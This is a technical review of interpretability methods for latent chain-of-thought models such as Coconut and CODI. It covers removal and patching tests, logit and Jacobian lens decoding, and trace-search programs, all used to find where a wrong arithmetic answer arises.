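
Even if a latent reasoner outperforms a model that answers directly, its latent steps may not be the reason. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, Coconut on GPT-2 scored 98.0% on ProsQA, compared with 76.0% for a model trained to answer directly. But Coconut's curriculum includes written solutions, which the direct model was not trained on, so the higher score may come from training on those solutions.

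To control for this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a method from Cywiński and colleagues (2025) and trained each model to work in three modes: answering directly, writing out the steps, or using latent thoughts. A marker in the input selects the mode. On ProsQA, the GPT-2 model scored 94.2% with or without Coconut's thoughts. Across all the models and both logic datasets, latent reasoning scored within 0.4 points of answering directly.

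The arithmetic results are less clear.

| Three-mode model on GSM8k-Aug | Direct answer | Latent thoughts | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |

The largest gain from latent thoughts was 5.9 points, and CODI on Llama did slightly worse with them than without them. Cywiński and colleagues found that latent thoughts improved CODI on Llama by about 4.9 points, but this is far below the 24.7-point gain that Shen and colleagues had reported between separately trained models.

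However, the three-mode training may have weakened the latent reasoning. Latent accuracy was 5.6 to 22.3 points lower than in the models Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained only for latent reasoning, while accuracy with written steps fell by at most 5.8 points. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the logic problems don't require latent thoughts, but weaker evidence about whether arithmetic does.

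A model can also depend on its thoughts even if different training could have taught it to do equally well without them. If it has learned to store intermediate results in them, a wrong result can make the answer wrong. An engineer debugging an existing model needs to know whether its answers depend on the thoughts, and the replacement test checks this more directly than the three-mode comparison does.

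### Larger models and shortcuts

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested Coconut on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One experiment swapped reasoning between multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exams. Swapping written chains changed 53% to 75% of the answers and cut accuracy by 19 to 50 points. Swapping latent thoughts changed 8% to 23% of the answers, but accuracy never fell by more than 3.4 points. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after it, although 17.9% of the answers had changed. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this effect, so the engineer should also record the flip rate, the share of problems whose answer changes.

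Another experiment used probes to find directions in the hidden vectors associated with a concept, then shifted the vectors along those directions. When the aim was to give the models a happier persona, shifting the written reasoning raised the share of successful outputs for Qwen 2.5 7B from 8% to 93.75%, while shifting the latent thoughts raised it only from 7.5% to 9.5%. The results were similar when the aim was to change how the models responded to harmful requests, although the gap for Qwen was small, at 11.9% for written reasoning and 9.6% for latent thoughts.

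Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent thoughts are mostly placeholders, but their set-up made that result more likely. They trained these models to use latent thoughts on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the thoughts unnecessary, then tested the models on unrelated tasks. The models may never have learned to put anything useful in their thoughts. The swap comparison is also uneven, because a written chain may name an answer option that the model can copy. Three of the four models scored between 24% and 37% with swapped chains, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

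In their shortcut experiments, they examined what a model might be using instead of its latent steps. They trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on MMLU questions altered so that option C was correct about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original data.

They then used HotpotQA, whose questions require linking facts from several passages, and added a passage about the correct answer that did not state it outright. A model trained with these passages scored nearly 100% when the test questions had them too, and 13% when they did not. When the passage was about a wrong answer, accuracy fell to almost zero. A model trained without such passages scored slightly above 60% on all three tests.

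These failures would be hard to trace to a latent step, since the model appears to choose its answer from a cue in the question. The experiments do not establish that latent reasoning causes the shortcuts, because they compare Coconut on biased and unbiased data, and a model that writes its steps might learn the same shortcuts from the biased data. On HotpotQA, errors caused by the misleading passage rose from 20% after the first round of training to nearly 100% from the second round onward. Latent thoughts began to replace written steps in the second round, but by then the model had also seen the biased data twice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of why Coconut relies on shortcuts is largely speculative.

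### Influence without necessity

Aswal and colleagues object to sorting thoughts into those a model uses and those it bypasses. A network may have several ways to reach the same answer, so it can use another when the thoughts are missing. The thoughts may have affected the answer when they were present.

Patching all the latent thoughts from one problem into a run on another measures how much the thoughts influence the output. On arithmetic with GPT-2, this moved the output of both Coconut and CODI strongly towards the first problem's answer. With Llama, it still moved CODI's output but had almost no effect on Coconut's. On ProsQA with GPT-2, it had no effect on either model.

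They found some influence on ProsQA only when they amplified the parts of each thought to which the answer was most sensitive, by as much as 100 times in some runs. For Coconut on GPT-2, strongly amplifying these parts changed more answers than amplifying random directions by the same amount. This shows that the thoughts can affect the answer, but it is weak evidence that they contributed to an ordinary mistake, because a vector amplified that far is unlike any in a normal run.

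The objection is useful for debugging because it points out that average accuracy can't show what happened in one run. Carmen's model might answer 75 with its thoughts and 70, the correct answer, without them. The model would then not have needed the thoughts to get the right answer, but they would have been involved in producing the wrong one. An engineer should therefore repeat the tests on the failed problem, using thoughts from several other problems with different answers.

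If the model answers 75 every time, the question alone is enough to produce the mistake, and changing the question's numbers or wording is a better way to look for the cause. If the answer changes, the thoughts affect it, but they do not necessarily contain the error. They may have encoded 30 and 40 correctly, and the model may have added the two numbers wrongly while writing the answer.

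## Decoding latent thoughts to find a wrong intermediate result

Once the engineer has found that Carmen's wrong total depends on the latent thoughts, they can decode the thoughts to work out which numbers they hold. This is the closest anyone can come to marking the first wrong step in a continuous-thought model. The engineer reads a value from each vector and looks for the earliest one that differs from the gold trace. Readings of 30, 40 and 75 would point to an error in the addition, and readings of 30, 45 and 75 to an error in the second product.

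Decoding latent thoughts works only if the model stores each intermediate result in a vector that the engineer can identify and a decoder can read. The evidence for this comes from small models and short arithmetic problems, and it is much stronger for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Where CODI stores its intermediate results

Cywiński and colleagues (2025), whose results Dilgren and Wiegreffe build on, looked for these values in a CODI model based on Llama 1B. Each problem took three steps. In one, a team has 3 members, recruits 5 more, and then every member recruits 2 people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth, but most of the other readings made little sense. No vector showed 24, probably because the written solutions that CODI learns from leave out the last step.

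They then used activation patching to test whether the model relied on the two values. They replaced one vector at a time with an average from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate value. It fell if they had a different value, but only when the third or fifth vector was replaced.

In another test, they replaced the fifth vector with an average vector representing a different value. For example, if the new vector represented 20 instead of 16, the team would total 28. The model gave the answer that followed from the new value much more often than it did after a random replacement. The rate was still not very high, perhaps because the question still implied the original answer.

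This is good evidence that CODI stores and uses the values, but the problems were unusually uniform. They came from 20 templates filled with numbers from 1 to 10, so the same step was always in the same vector. The intermediate values also still had a high probability on problems the model got wrong. Decoding those failures would often show no error in the thoughts, so the last step would be the likely source of the mistake.

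### Longer calculations hide their early steps

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan tested whether CODI keeps every intermediate result when there are more of them. They trained a three-layer CODI model on calculations in which each new input *x* updates a running value *s*:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

The last part means that only the remainder after division by 50 counts. With the inputs 7, 9 and 3, the value goes from 7 to 14 (7 × 9 + 1 is 64, which leaves 14) and then to 43. This two-step problem has only one intermediate result, 14.

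Liang and Pan could read that result with the logit lens at all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. To find out where it affected the answer, they changed the second input so that the run went wrong, then restored vectors from the correct run one position at a time. Restoring the marker before the first thought brought accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first thought brought back about 80% and the second up to about 70%, but restoring later thoughts brought back nothing, although the value could still be decoded there with a probe. A wrong value in thought 5 would therefore be a copy of an earlier mistake, and correcting only that copy would not help.

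The last input never became readable in the thoughts. At the answer position, the model took it from the question and combined it with the stored result, which agrees with what Cywiński and colleagues found. A mistake in the final step therefore produces no wrong thought to decode.

Both intermediate results were also readable in three-step problems. In problems with four to 31 steps, only the last one or two results were readable. Giving the model as many as 20 thoughts did not reliably make the earlier results readable. If such a model goes wrong at the second of seven steps, the first value an engineer can read may be the result of the sixth step, and an error in any earlier step could have made that result wrong.

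Liang and Pan attribute the missing results to the information lost at each step. Multiplying by 25 modulo 50 leaves a remainder of 0 or 25, so the next value depends only on whether the previous one was odd or even. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information, so a model often needs only a rough summary of the early steps. When they replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, no step lost information. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result became unreadable. They found the same difference between steps that lose information and steps that don't in a second task, which used lookup tables instead of arithmetic.

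This may not apply to ordinary word problems, since later steps rarely erase earlier ones. But in tests on these problems, the traces also become less readable as the solutions get longer.

### Searching backwards for a known solution

Reading vectors by eye is slow, and readers can easily see what they expect to see. Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a backtracking search program that checks whether a model's latent thoughts contain a complete gold trace. It uses the logit lens to list the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent vector and at the answer.

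The program searches backward from the end of the solution. On Carmen's problem, it first checks that 70 is among the ten tokens at the answer, then goes back through the vectors looking for 30 and 40, the operands of the last step. When it finds 40 at vector 4, it starts looking for 5 and 8 as well, and finds both at vector 3. It finds 30 at vector 1, and 10 and 3 at vector 0. Every operand comes before its result, so the program counts the whole trace as found. It ignores plus and times signs because they rarely appear in the thoughts.

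The share of correct answers for which the program found at least one valid trace depends heavily on whether it may take operands straight from the question instead of finding them in the vectors.

| Where operands may come from | Coconut on GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vectors only | 65% | 8% to 17% |
| Latent vectors or the question | 93% | 65% to 71% |

The other three models (Coconut on Llama and CODI on both base models) generally store results but not operands, so an engineer may be able to read a result such as 40 without seeing the numbers it was computed from.

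As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases. This control is fairly weak because the numbers in another problem's solution mostly don't appear in this question or its answer. Wrong solutions built from the question's own numbers would make a harder test.

Sometimes the search fails even though the thoughts are readable. In one problem, Coconut added three numbers in a single step, but the list of valid traces had no solution that short. In another, it seemed to store 30% as 30, while the gold trace had 30/100. In a third, the program found everything except the intermediate result 21, although 210 and 2100 were among the top tokens. The search also fails more often on longer problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, it succeeded on 99% of correctly answered two-step problems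 but only 38% of five-step ones. For CODI on GPT-2, the rate fell from 85% to 20% over the same range.

On wrong answers, the search found a gold trace in 24% to 36% of cases, even with the question's numbers allowed. When decoding works, it can locate the same error a reviewer would mark in a written solution, as it did in one of these problems. Bailey gets an allowance of $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question asks how much she had at the start. The answer is 100 − 40 = 60, but Coconut answered 140. The top number was 40 at vector 1 and 140 at vector 4, and 60 ranked sixth at the answer. The model got the first step right, then apparently added the 40 instead of subtracting it.

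### Proposing steps and testing them

Backtracking search needs a gold trace and can only detect whether that trace is present, so it cannot reconstruct a different, mistaken solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second program, forward chaining, is designed to recover whatever steps the model took.

At each vector, the method takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It then lists the ways to reach that result from two or three operands using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The operands can be results from earlier vectors, numbers that rank highly just before the current vector, or numbers in the question.

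Often, several calculations could have produced the decoded number, so the program tests them by changing the question. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number of medals given out is 10 times what they have together. The top number decoded from vector 2 of a CODI model was 17, which could come from either 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Top number at vector 2 |
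|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The second candidate passes one of its three tests, so one pass is weak evidence. The program allows three tests per candidate, and the user decides how many a candidate must pass. Finally, the program works back from the step that gives the model's answer, collecting the steps that supplied its operands. It counts the trace as verified if every step in it has passed.

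For Coconut on GPT-2, the program verified a trace for 93% of correct answers when a step had to pass one test, 84% when it had to pass two and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate for Coconut on Llama was up to 49 percentage points lower, which fits the earlier evidence that that model depends less on its latent thoughts. The rates for the two CODI models differed by no more than 8 points.

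These figures come from 460 of the 1,319 test problems. The numbers in the question and the solution had to be single tokens and all different so that the program could identify which one to change. Each step also has to depend on something in the question. A step that relies on general knowledge, such as the number of days in a week, may have nothing to change. Logic problems are also hard to test because many of their steps have the same result, "true" or "false".

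### Forward chaining on Carmen's faulty run

Carmen's question meets these conditions. Suppose the top number in the failed run is 30 at vector 1, 45 at vector 4 and 75 at vector 6. The program would probably get 10 × 3 = 30 right. If the number of crosswords is raised to 4, vector 1 should change to 40.

At vector 4, it could not suggest 5 × 8 = 45, because it proposes only correct calculations. It would have to find another route to 45, such as 30 + 10 + 5 or, if it calculates from left to right, 10 + 5 × 3. Suppose the model is really multiplying the sudoku numbers, and gets 6 × 8 right but 5 × 8 wrong. The tests would then come out as follows.

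| Change to the question | 30 + 10 + 5 predicts | 10 + 5 × 3 predicts | Top number at vector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudokus take 6 minutes | 46 | 48 | 48 |
| Carmen solves 4 crosswords | 55 | 60 | 45 |
| Crosswords take 11 minutes | 49 | 48 | 45 |

The first candidate fails every test. The second passes once by coincidence, because 16 × 3 and 6 × 8 are both 48, so the loosest setting would accept a step that the model never took. A stricter setting would leave the step at vector 4 unverified, though the program could still find 30 + 45 = 75. The engineer would then have a trace with one unexplained number, located where the error is.

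The engineer can also test the step that the question calls for even though its result is wrong, which the program does not do. If the number of sudokus is changed from 8 to 7 and vector 4 changes to 35, the vector evidently holds the sudoku product and the mistake is specific to 5 × 8. If the vector changes to 40, the model may be counting one sudoku too many, computing 5 × 9 = 45 for 8 sudokus and 5 × 8 = 40 for 7, which would begin to explain the error.

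Bailey's problem would be easier for the program because Coconut's mistake there was to add when it should have subtracted, and 100 + 40 = 140 is correct arithmetic. Forward chaining is therefore better for finding a wrong plan than a wrong calculation.

### Decoding fails most often on wrong answers

For Coconut on GPT-2, forward chaining verified traces for wrong answers up to 62 percentage points less often than for right ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps on the problems it gets wrong, which makes it more likely to miscalculate. The gap is probably also larger because the program cannot propose a wrong calculation. A model that has made an error may also follow different steps when a number in the question changes, and the test would then fail even if the proposed step was right.

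The method is poorly suited to debugging because it usually recovers the reasoning when the answer is right but usually fails when there is an error to find.

However, failure to find a verified trace is evidence that the answer is wrong. Coconut on GPT-2 answers about 33% of the arithmetic test correctly. If that rate also holds for the 460 problems, applying the 62-point gap to each of the three settings in turn implies that between 85% and 95% of answers without a verified trace would be wrong, compared with 67% of all answers. Between 60% and 87% of answers with a verified trace would be right. This method can detect errors without an answer key, but it takes extra runs for every step, and a missing trace does not always show which vector caused the error.

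Both programs also leave open whether the model uses what they find. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the recovered traces as plausible hypotheses. Changing the question shows which numbers a vector's value depends on, but not whether the answer depends on that value.

### The same readings in models without latent recurrence

If readable intermediate results come from passing thoughts forward, they should be rare in a model that passes nothing forward, such as the pause model in Aswal and colleagues' removal tests. They checked this by applying the logit lens to the thought positions of several models, including this one, and counting how often the lens produced a correct intermediate result.

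With GPT-2 as the base model, the pause model produced them more often than CODI did. Earlier work had noticed that CODI seems to alternate between storing numbers at one thought and calculating with them at the next. Aswal and colleagues found a similar alternation in Coconut and in a model trained only to write its reasoning. With Llama as the base model, CODI's strict alternation disappeared, so an engineer who used it to choose which vectors to read would be misled after switching base models.

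They also tested whether the first thought holds the first step, the second thought the second step, and so on. The match became much worse at later steps in every model. An engineer who compares the thoughts with a written solution one by one may therefore mistake a correct result for an error because it sits at an unexpected position.

Higher accuracy did not come with more readable values either. On Llama, the mixed-stage version of Coconut was more accurate than CODI, but its thoughts gave fewer readable results than an untrained control did. Its accuracy hardly depended on those thoughts, so they may have contained little to read.

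This comparison undermines the claim that readable values prove the model reasons step by step from one thought to the next. It is less of a problem for using decoding to debug. The pause model can still calculate 40 at one position and use it when it writes the answer, and if it calculates 45 there instead, decoding may still reveal the mistake. But the engineer has to check that the answer depends on the decoded value. Cywiński and colleagues checked this for CODI by patching, on their three-step templates. Measuring attention can't replace this check, because even an untrained GPT-2 gave considerable attention to thought positions when Aswal and colleagues inserted them.

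### When one thought may hold several candidates

So far each vector has held one result. But because a latent thought is never reduced to a single word, it could in principle hold several plausible next steps at once, as Kshirsagar explains. Researchers call this superposition.

Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked out how a model could use it to search a network of categories, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe. After *i* thoughts, the vector would be the average of the embeddings of all the categories within reach in *i* steps:

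$$h_i = \frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{v \in R_i} e(v)$$

where *R*ᵢ is the set of those categories. They trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch on a version of ProsQA, and its thoughts did resemble the reachable categories more than the others.

Researchers disagree about whether models that start out as ordinary language models also keep several lines of reasoning going at once. The ProsQA results from Dilgren and Wiegreffe and from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' *The Illusion of Superposition?* suggest that they do not. But *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) interprets plots of the vectors' movements as evidence that Coconut keeps all its lines of reasoning going at once, while CODI's settle into two groups. Such plots can suggest a mechanism, but they don't test whether the answer depends on it.

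Aswal and colleagues repeated the original measurement on several hundred problems. They varied the number of thoughts, made the model begin a written step after the last one, and recorded the probability of each category at the matching distance from the start. For Coconut, the probability of the right categories rose with more thoughts and the spread across candidates shrank, as the search account predicts. The same happened with the pause model, even though it passes nothing from one thought to the next. The probability was also mostly on categories that lead to the answer, whereas a real superposition should include wrong candidates that have not yet been ruled out. On arithmetic, few thoughts in any model gave two or more intermediate results.

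On balance, the evidence is against superposition in the models engineers are most likely to debug. If it did occur, "the wrong step" would have no clear meaning. Suppose vector 4 gives 40 a probability of 0.5 and 45 a probability of 0.4, and the run ends in 75. The mistake would be in the later choice between 40 and 45. Vector 4 itself would not be wrong, because its top candidate is right and a parallel search normally includes some wrong candidates.

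An engineer could instead look for the point at which the right candidate fell behind and did not recover. Defining the error this way also covers some ordinary failures. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that when a wrong answer still contained a gold trace, the model encoded a wrong trace more strongly. On Bailey's problem, it is more useful to know that 140 was ahead of 60 than that both were present.

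### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats every vector as if the model were about to turn it into a word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which does not make this assumption. It measures how a small change to a vector would affect the model's output, immediately and later in the text.

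For a hidden vector *h* at layer ℓ and position *t*, the Jacobian is the table of numbers that describes how each part of *h* influences each part of the final-layer vectors at that position and the ones after it. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over positions and over a thousand pieces of text, then use the average to translate the vector before it goes through the output matrix *W*:

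$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where "norm" rescales the vector as the model normally does before choosing a word. The averaging matters because it picks out what a vector generally disposes the model to say, whatever the particular text.

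The lens can reveal ideas that appear in neither the input nor the next word. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read buggy code, the readings showed that the model had detected the bug. The readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version only covers ideas that fit into a single token, so, like the logit lens, it has trouble with long numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, points out that the directions the lens finds are also useful for changing a vector, which is mostly not true of the logit lens. In Carmen's run, an engineer could swap the amounts of "45" and "40" in a vector without changing the rest of it.

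The Jacobian lens would need some adaptation to work on Coconut, whose thoughts are final-layer vectors. In an ordinary model, a final-layer vector affects only the prediction at its own position, so the Jacobian lens would rank the tokens exactly as the logit lens does. Coconut feeds that vector back in as the next input, so it can influence everything that follows. The engineer would therefore have to calculate the Jacobian with the latent loop running, and average over latent reasoning instead of ordinary text. Aswal and colleagues suggest a test of this kind as a next step, to find out whether the parts of a thought that influence the answer also have readable descriptions.

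*J-CoT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar idea into the model. After each cycle, its latent reasoner passes on a set of weights on vocabulary tokens instead of an ordinary hidden vector. An engineer could list the tokens with the largest weights. But the model still uses full hidden vectors within a cycle, so the list could show a wrong number without showing how it arose.

Readings from the Jacobian lens need the same causal check as those from the logit lens. Aswal and colleagues cite a case in which Jacobian lens readings suggested that a model was following a certain strategy, but interventions on the same directions did not confirm this.

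### Describing a vector in sentences

Another approach is to train a language model to take a hidden vector as input and describe it in words. For vector 4, it might produce "the sudokus took 45 minutes", which gives both the number and what it refers to. The model could also describe numbers and ideas that take up several tokens.

Such a description would need careful checking, because the describing model might do the multiplication itself, as a flexible probe might, or fill in what problems of this type usually contain. The test from forward chaining would help: an engineer could change the number of sudokus, run the reasoner again and see whether the description changes to match. Without that test, a fluent but false description could mislead the engineer more easily than a meaningless token from the logit lens.

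The describing model is also difficult to train because it needs examples of vectors paired with correct descriptions. A gold trace can supply a correct description only when the vector holds the gold value. Vectors from failed runs often hold other values, so the describing model would have the fewest reliable examples for the vectors an engineer most needs to decode.

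## Editing and patching latent thoughts to test where the error arose

In Carmen's failed run, the logit lens showed 30 at vector 1, 45 at vector 4 and 75 at vector 6, but this doesn't prove that the wrong total came from the 45. In a written solution, the engineer would change 45 to 40, let the model continue and see whether it reached 70. To run the same test on latent thoughts, the engineer replaces one thought and lets the model redo everything after it.

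*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes the procedure for Coconut and CODI. The model first answers the question normally. On a second run, the engineer keeps the thoughts before position *t*, overwrites thought *t*, has the model recompute every later thought and compares the two answers. The flip rate at position *t* is the share of problems on which the answers differ. The model has to recompute the later thoughts because they may contain the old mistake. If the engineer corrected vector 4 but not vector 6, the model might still read 75 from vector 6.

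### Nobody can write down the corrected vector

In a written reasoning step, an engineer can correct 45 to 40 by changing one digit. A latent thought in GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers, and although the gold trace gives the correct product, nobody knows which 768 numbers would represent 40 in this model at this point in the problem. The engineer therefore has to substitute some other list, and what they can conclude from a changed answer depends on which one they choose.

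Replacing a thought with zeros is simplest and needs no data, but it can be misleading, as the chess model's collapse showed. An average over many problems looks more normal and removes whatever is specific to Carmen's problem. Random noise blurs the thought, but too little may leave the content intact. Aswal and colleagues added noise to GPT-2 models' thoughts, scaling the noise to the typical difference between one position's average and the overall average, and accuracy held up.

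*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* compares six such replacements on CODI with Llama 1B: zeros, two kinds of average and three kinds of noise. The same positions tended to be sensitive with each replacement, although weaker noise changed fewer answers, so the ranking of positions may be fairly robust. But all six remove or blur information, so they can show that the answer depends on vector 4 but not that vector 4 is wrong.

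To test whether it is wrong, the engineer needs a vector that holds 40, which could come from a similar problem that the model gets right. Suppose the model correctly solves a version with 2 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 5 sudokus at 8 minutes each, where the products are 20 and 40 and the total is 60. The engineer copies vector 4 from that run into Carmen's failed run, and the model recomputes vectors 5 and 6.

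| Answer after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 70 | The model added the copied 40 to its own 30 |
| 60 | The copied vector also carried the other problem's total, or its first product |
| 75 | The model got 45 from somewhere else, or never used vector 4 |
| Another number | The copied vector disrupted the calculation |

The donor problem, which supplies the vector, needs a different total from Carmen's. If it had 3 crosswords, its total would also be 70, and the engineer couldn't tell whether the patch had corrected the product or copied the final answer.

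The engineer can also run the test in reverse and copy vector 4 from Carmen's failed run into the successful one. If the answer changes from 60 to 65, the failed run's vector carries 45 into a calculation that was otherwise correct. Getting 70 in the first test and 65 in the reverse test would be strong evidence that the error was already present at vector 4. The error could still have arisen earlier, so the engineer would have to repeat the test on vectors 1 to 3.

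This assumes that both runs store the second product at the same position and represent 40 the same way, whether it came from 5 × 8 or 8 × 5. Decoding both vectors first partly checks this. The assumption is safest when the problems share a template, as in the experiments by Cywiński and colleagues. Their averaged vectors are the closest substitute so far for a corrected vector, though they often failed to produce the answer implied by the new value. On an unusual word problem, the engineer may not find a suitable donor.

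### Some positions matter more than others

In its main experiments, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* replaces a latent thought with zeros. The researchers tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, Llama 1B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with six thoughts. On GSM8K, zeroing a single thought changed about 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. In several cases, the rate of changed answers peaked at a middle position. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's, and the stronger base models were less sensitive.

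The researchers conclude that arithmetic relies more on intermediate latent computation than commonsense questions do. The removal tests support this, but the flip rates exaggerate the difference. A small disturbance can turn 70 into 71, which counts as a flip, while a multiple-choice answer changes only if another option becomes more likely than the original. Stronger models may also be less sensitive simply because they assign higher probability to their answers.

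The flip rate's main drawback for debugging is that it counts every change of answer, whether 75 becomes 70, 70 becomes 75, or 75 becomes 12. GPT-2 gets most of these problems wrong, so many of its flips could be from one wrong answer to another, and an engineer should count corrections separately. The engineer should also compare positions within the failed run, because an average peak at vector 3 doesn't mean that Carmen's error arose there.

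### Influence that skips steps

A changed answer shows that a thought mattered but not how its effect reached the answer. To trace the effect, the researchers overwrote thought *t* and had the model answer immediately after a later thought, *s*. They supplied the tokens of the correct answer one at a time and measured how much the edit changed the model's predictions:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p^{(s)}_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell})\ \Big\|\ p^{(s)}_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell})\Big)\right], \qquad t < s$$

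Here *a* is the correct answer, *L* is its length in tokens, and the average is over all test problems. On Carmen's problem, *W*₂,₅ would measure how much zeroing thought 2 changes the model's predictions of "70" if it has to answer after thought 5. The values for every pair of thoughts form an influence matrix.

The researchers built the same kind of matrix for models that write their reasoning, and divided each solution into at most six steps. They calculated a locality score, the share of all influence that runs from a step to the next one. Six steps form 15 pairs, five of them adjacent, so the score would be 0.33 if every pair had equal influence. Written reasoning scored at least 0.6 on GSM8K with all three base models, so its influence graph is close to a chain. The latent models scored much lower. In Coconut, the strongest link from an early thought often led straight to the last one,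 while CODI's links varied more between base models.

These long links, which the researchers call skip connections, don't prove that the influence bypasses the thoughts in between. When the model recomputes thoughts 3, 4 and 5 after an edit to thought 2, the change can pass through all of them and still have its largest effect on an answer read after thought 6. The model also normally starts its answer at the last thought, so its predictions there may be more sensitive to any edit. To isolate a direct link, the engineer could edit thought 2 and hold thoughts 3 to 5 at their original values. If the answer still changes, some of the influence bypasses them.

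The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. Each written step is represented by the final-layer vector at its last token, and in an ordinary transformer that vector affects later text only through the choice of the next token. Coconut and CODI feed the whole vector back into the model, so an edit to it can affect later steps in more ways.

Still, neither latent model's design forces influence to follow a chain, because every position can attend to all earlier ones. This makes the first error step much less useful as a target. In a strict chain, correcting the first bad step and recomputing the rest removes everything that followed from it. With skip connections, the earliest wrong vector may have no effect on the answer, because the model takes the value from the question or from another thought. Or two vectors may each bring a mistake into the final step, so correcting the earlier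 one would leave the later one in place.

Even Carmen's correct solution skips a step, because the sum depends on the first product but the second product does not. If 30 is at vector 1 and 40 is at vector 4, vector 1 should influence the total without affecting vector 4. A skip connection is therefore not a sign of faulty reasoning. The engineer can look for the smallest set of vectors whose replacement fixes the answer, rather than the first vector that differs from the gold trace. Six thoughts give 15 pairs and 20 triples to test, which is manageable, although the engineer needs a suitable donor for every vector.

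### An answer can appear before the model has settled on it

Having the model answer after each thought can also show when it reaches the correct answer. Unlike the stable-match test, this requires an answer key. On CommonsenseQA, the correct answer usually appeared within the first few thoughts if it appeared at all. On GSM8K, the number of problems with a correct answer often kept growing up to the sixth thought.

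The researchers count a problem as solved from the first thought at which the correct answer appears, even if the model later switches to another answer. This inflates the count, particularly on multiple-choice questions, where a model that keeps changing its answer has several chances to hit the right option. But the earlier answers are useful for debugging. If Carmen's model would answer 70 after thought 3 and 75 after thought 4, the engineer has a good reason to examine thought 4 first.

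A further experiment looked at how firmly a model had settled on its answer. The researchers used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and kept only those to which the same model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. At each thought they estimated the probabilities of the two answers and took the smaller one:

$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\ p_{\text{no}}(t)\big)$$

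A score near 0 means one answer dominates, and 0.5 means the two answers are equally likely. The scores were low from the start when the researchers calculated the probabilities from the model's own output, but when they used a probe on the thoughts, the scores were much higher and fell clearly only at the last thought. They conclude that the output favors one answer early, while the thoughts keep the alternative available until late.

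The probe results may have a simpler explanation. A probe that can't decode the answer from a vector will give both options about the same probability, which produces a high score even if the vector doesn't contain both. The later drop might then mean that the answer becomes decodable at the last thought, not that the model selects it there. Patching can help decide between these explanations. If 75 is the more likely output after thought 2, but patching in a donor vector at thought 5 can still change the answer to 70, then the answer was not yet fixed at thought 2.

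### Restoring thoughts from a clean run

Aswal and colleagues used activation patching to measure how much each thought contributes, copying vectors from a clean run on one problem into a run on its partner problem. The table gives the indirect effect, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery of the clean output. The values come from the average divergences they report for arithmetic with GPT-2.

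| Vectors copied from the clean run | Coconut | CODI | Pause model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Thought 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Thought 3 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Thought 4 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Thought 5 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Thought 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| All six thoughts | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| All positions in the question | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Restoring any single thought recovered less than half of the output. Restoring all six together recovered much more, and for Coconut it recovered more than restoring the whole question. On ProsQA, where patching the thoughts had no effect, restoring the question recovered about 0.90 for Coconut on GPT-2.

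Patching the last thought had little effect in Coconut and CODI, perhaps because there were no later thoughts for the change to spread through. In the pause model, which passes nothing from one thought to the next, patching the last thought had about as much effect as patching the others. A stronger effect at thought 2 than at thought 6 would therefore be some evidence that the model builds on its early thoughts, but not that thought 2 contains the error.

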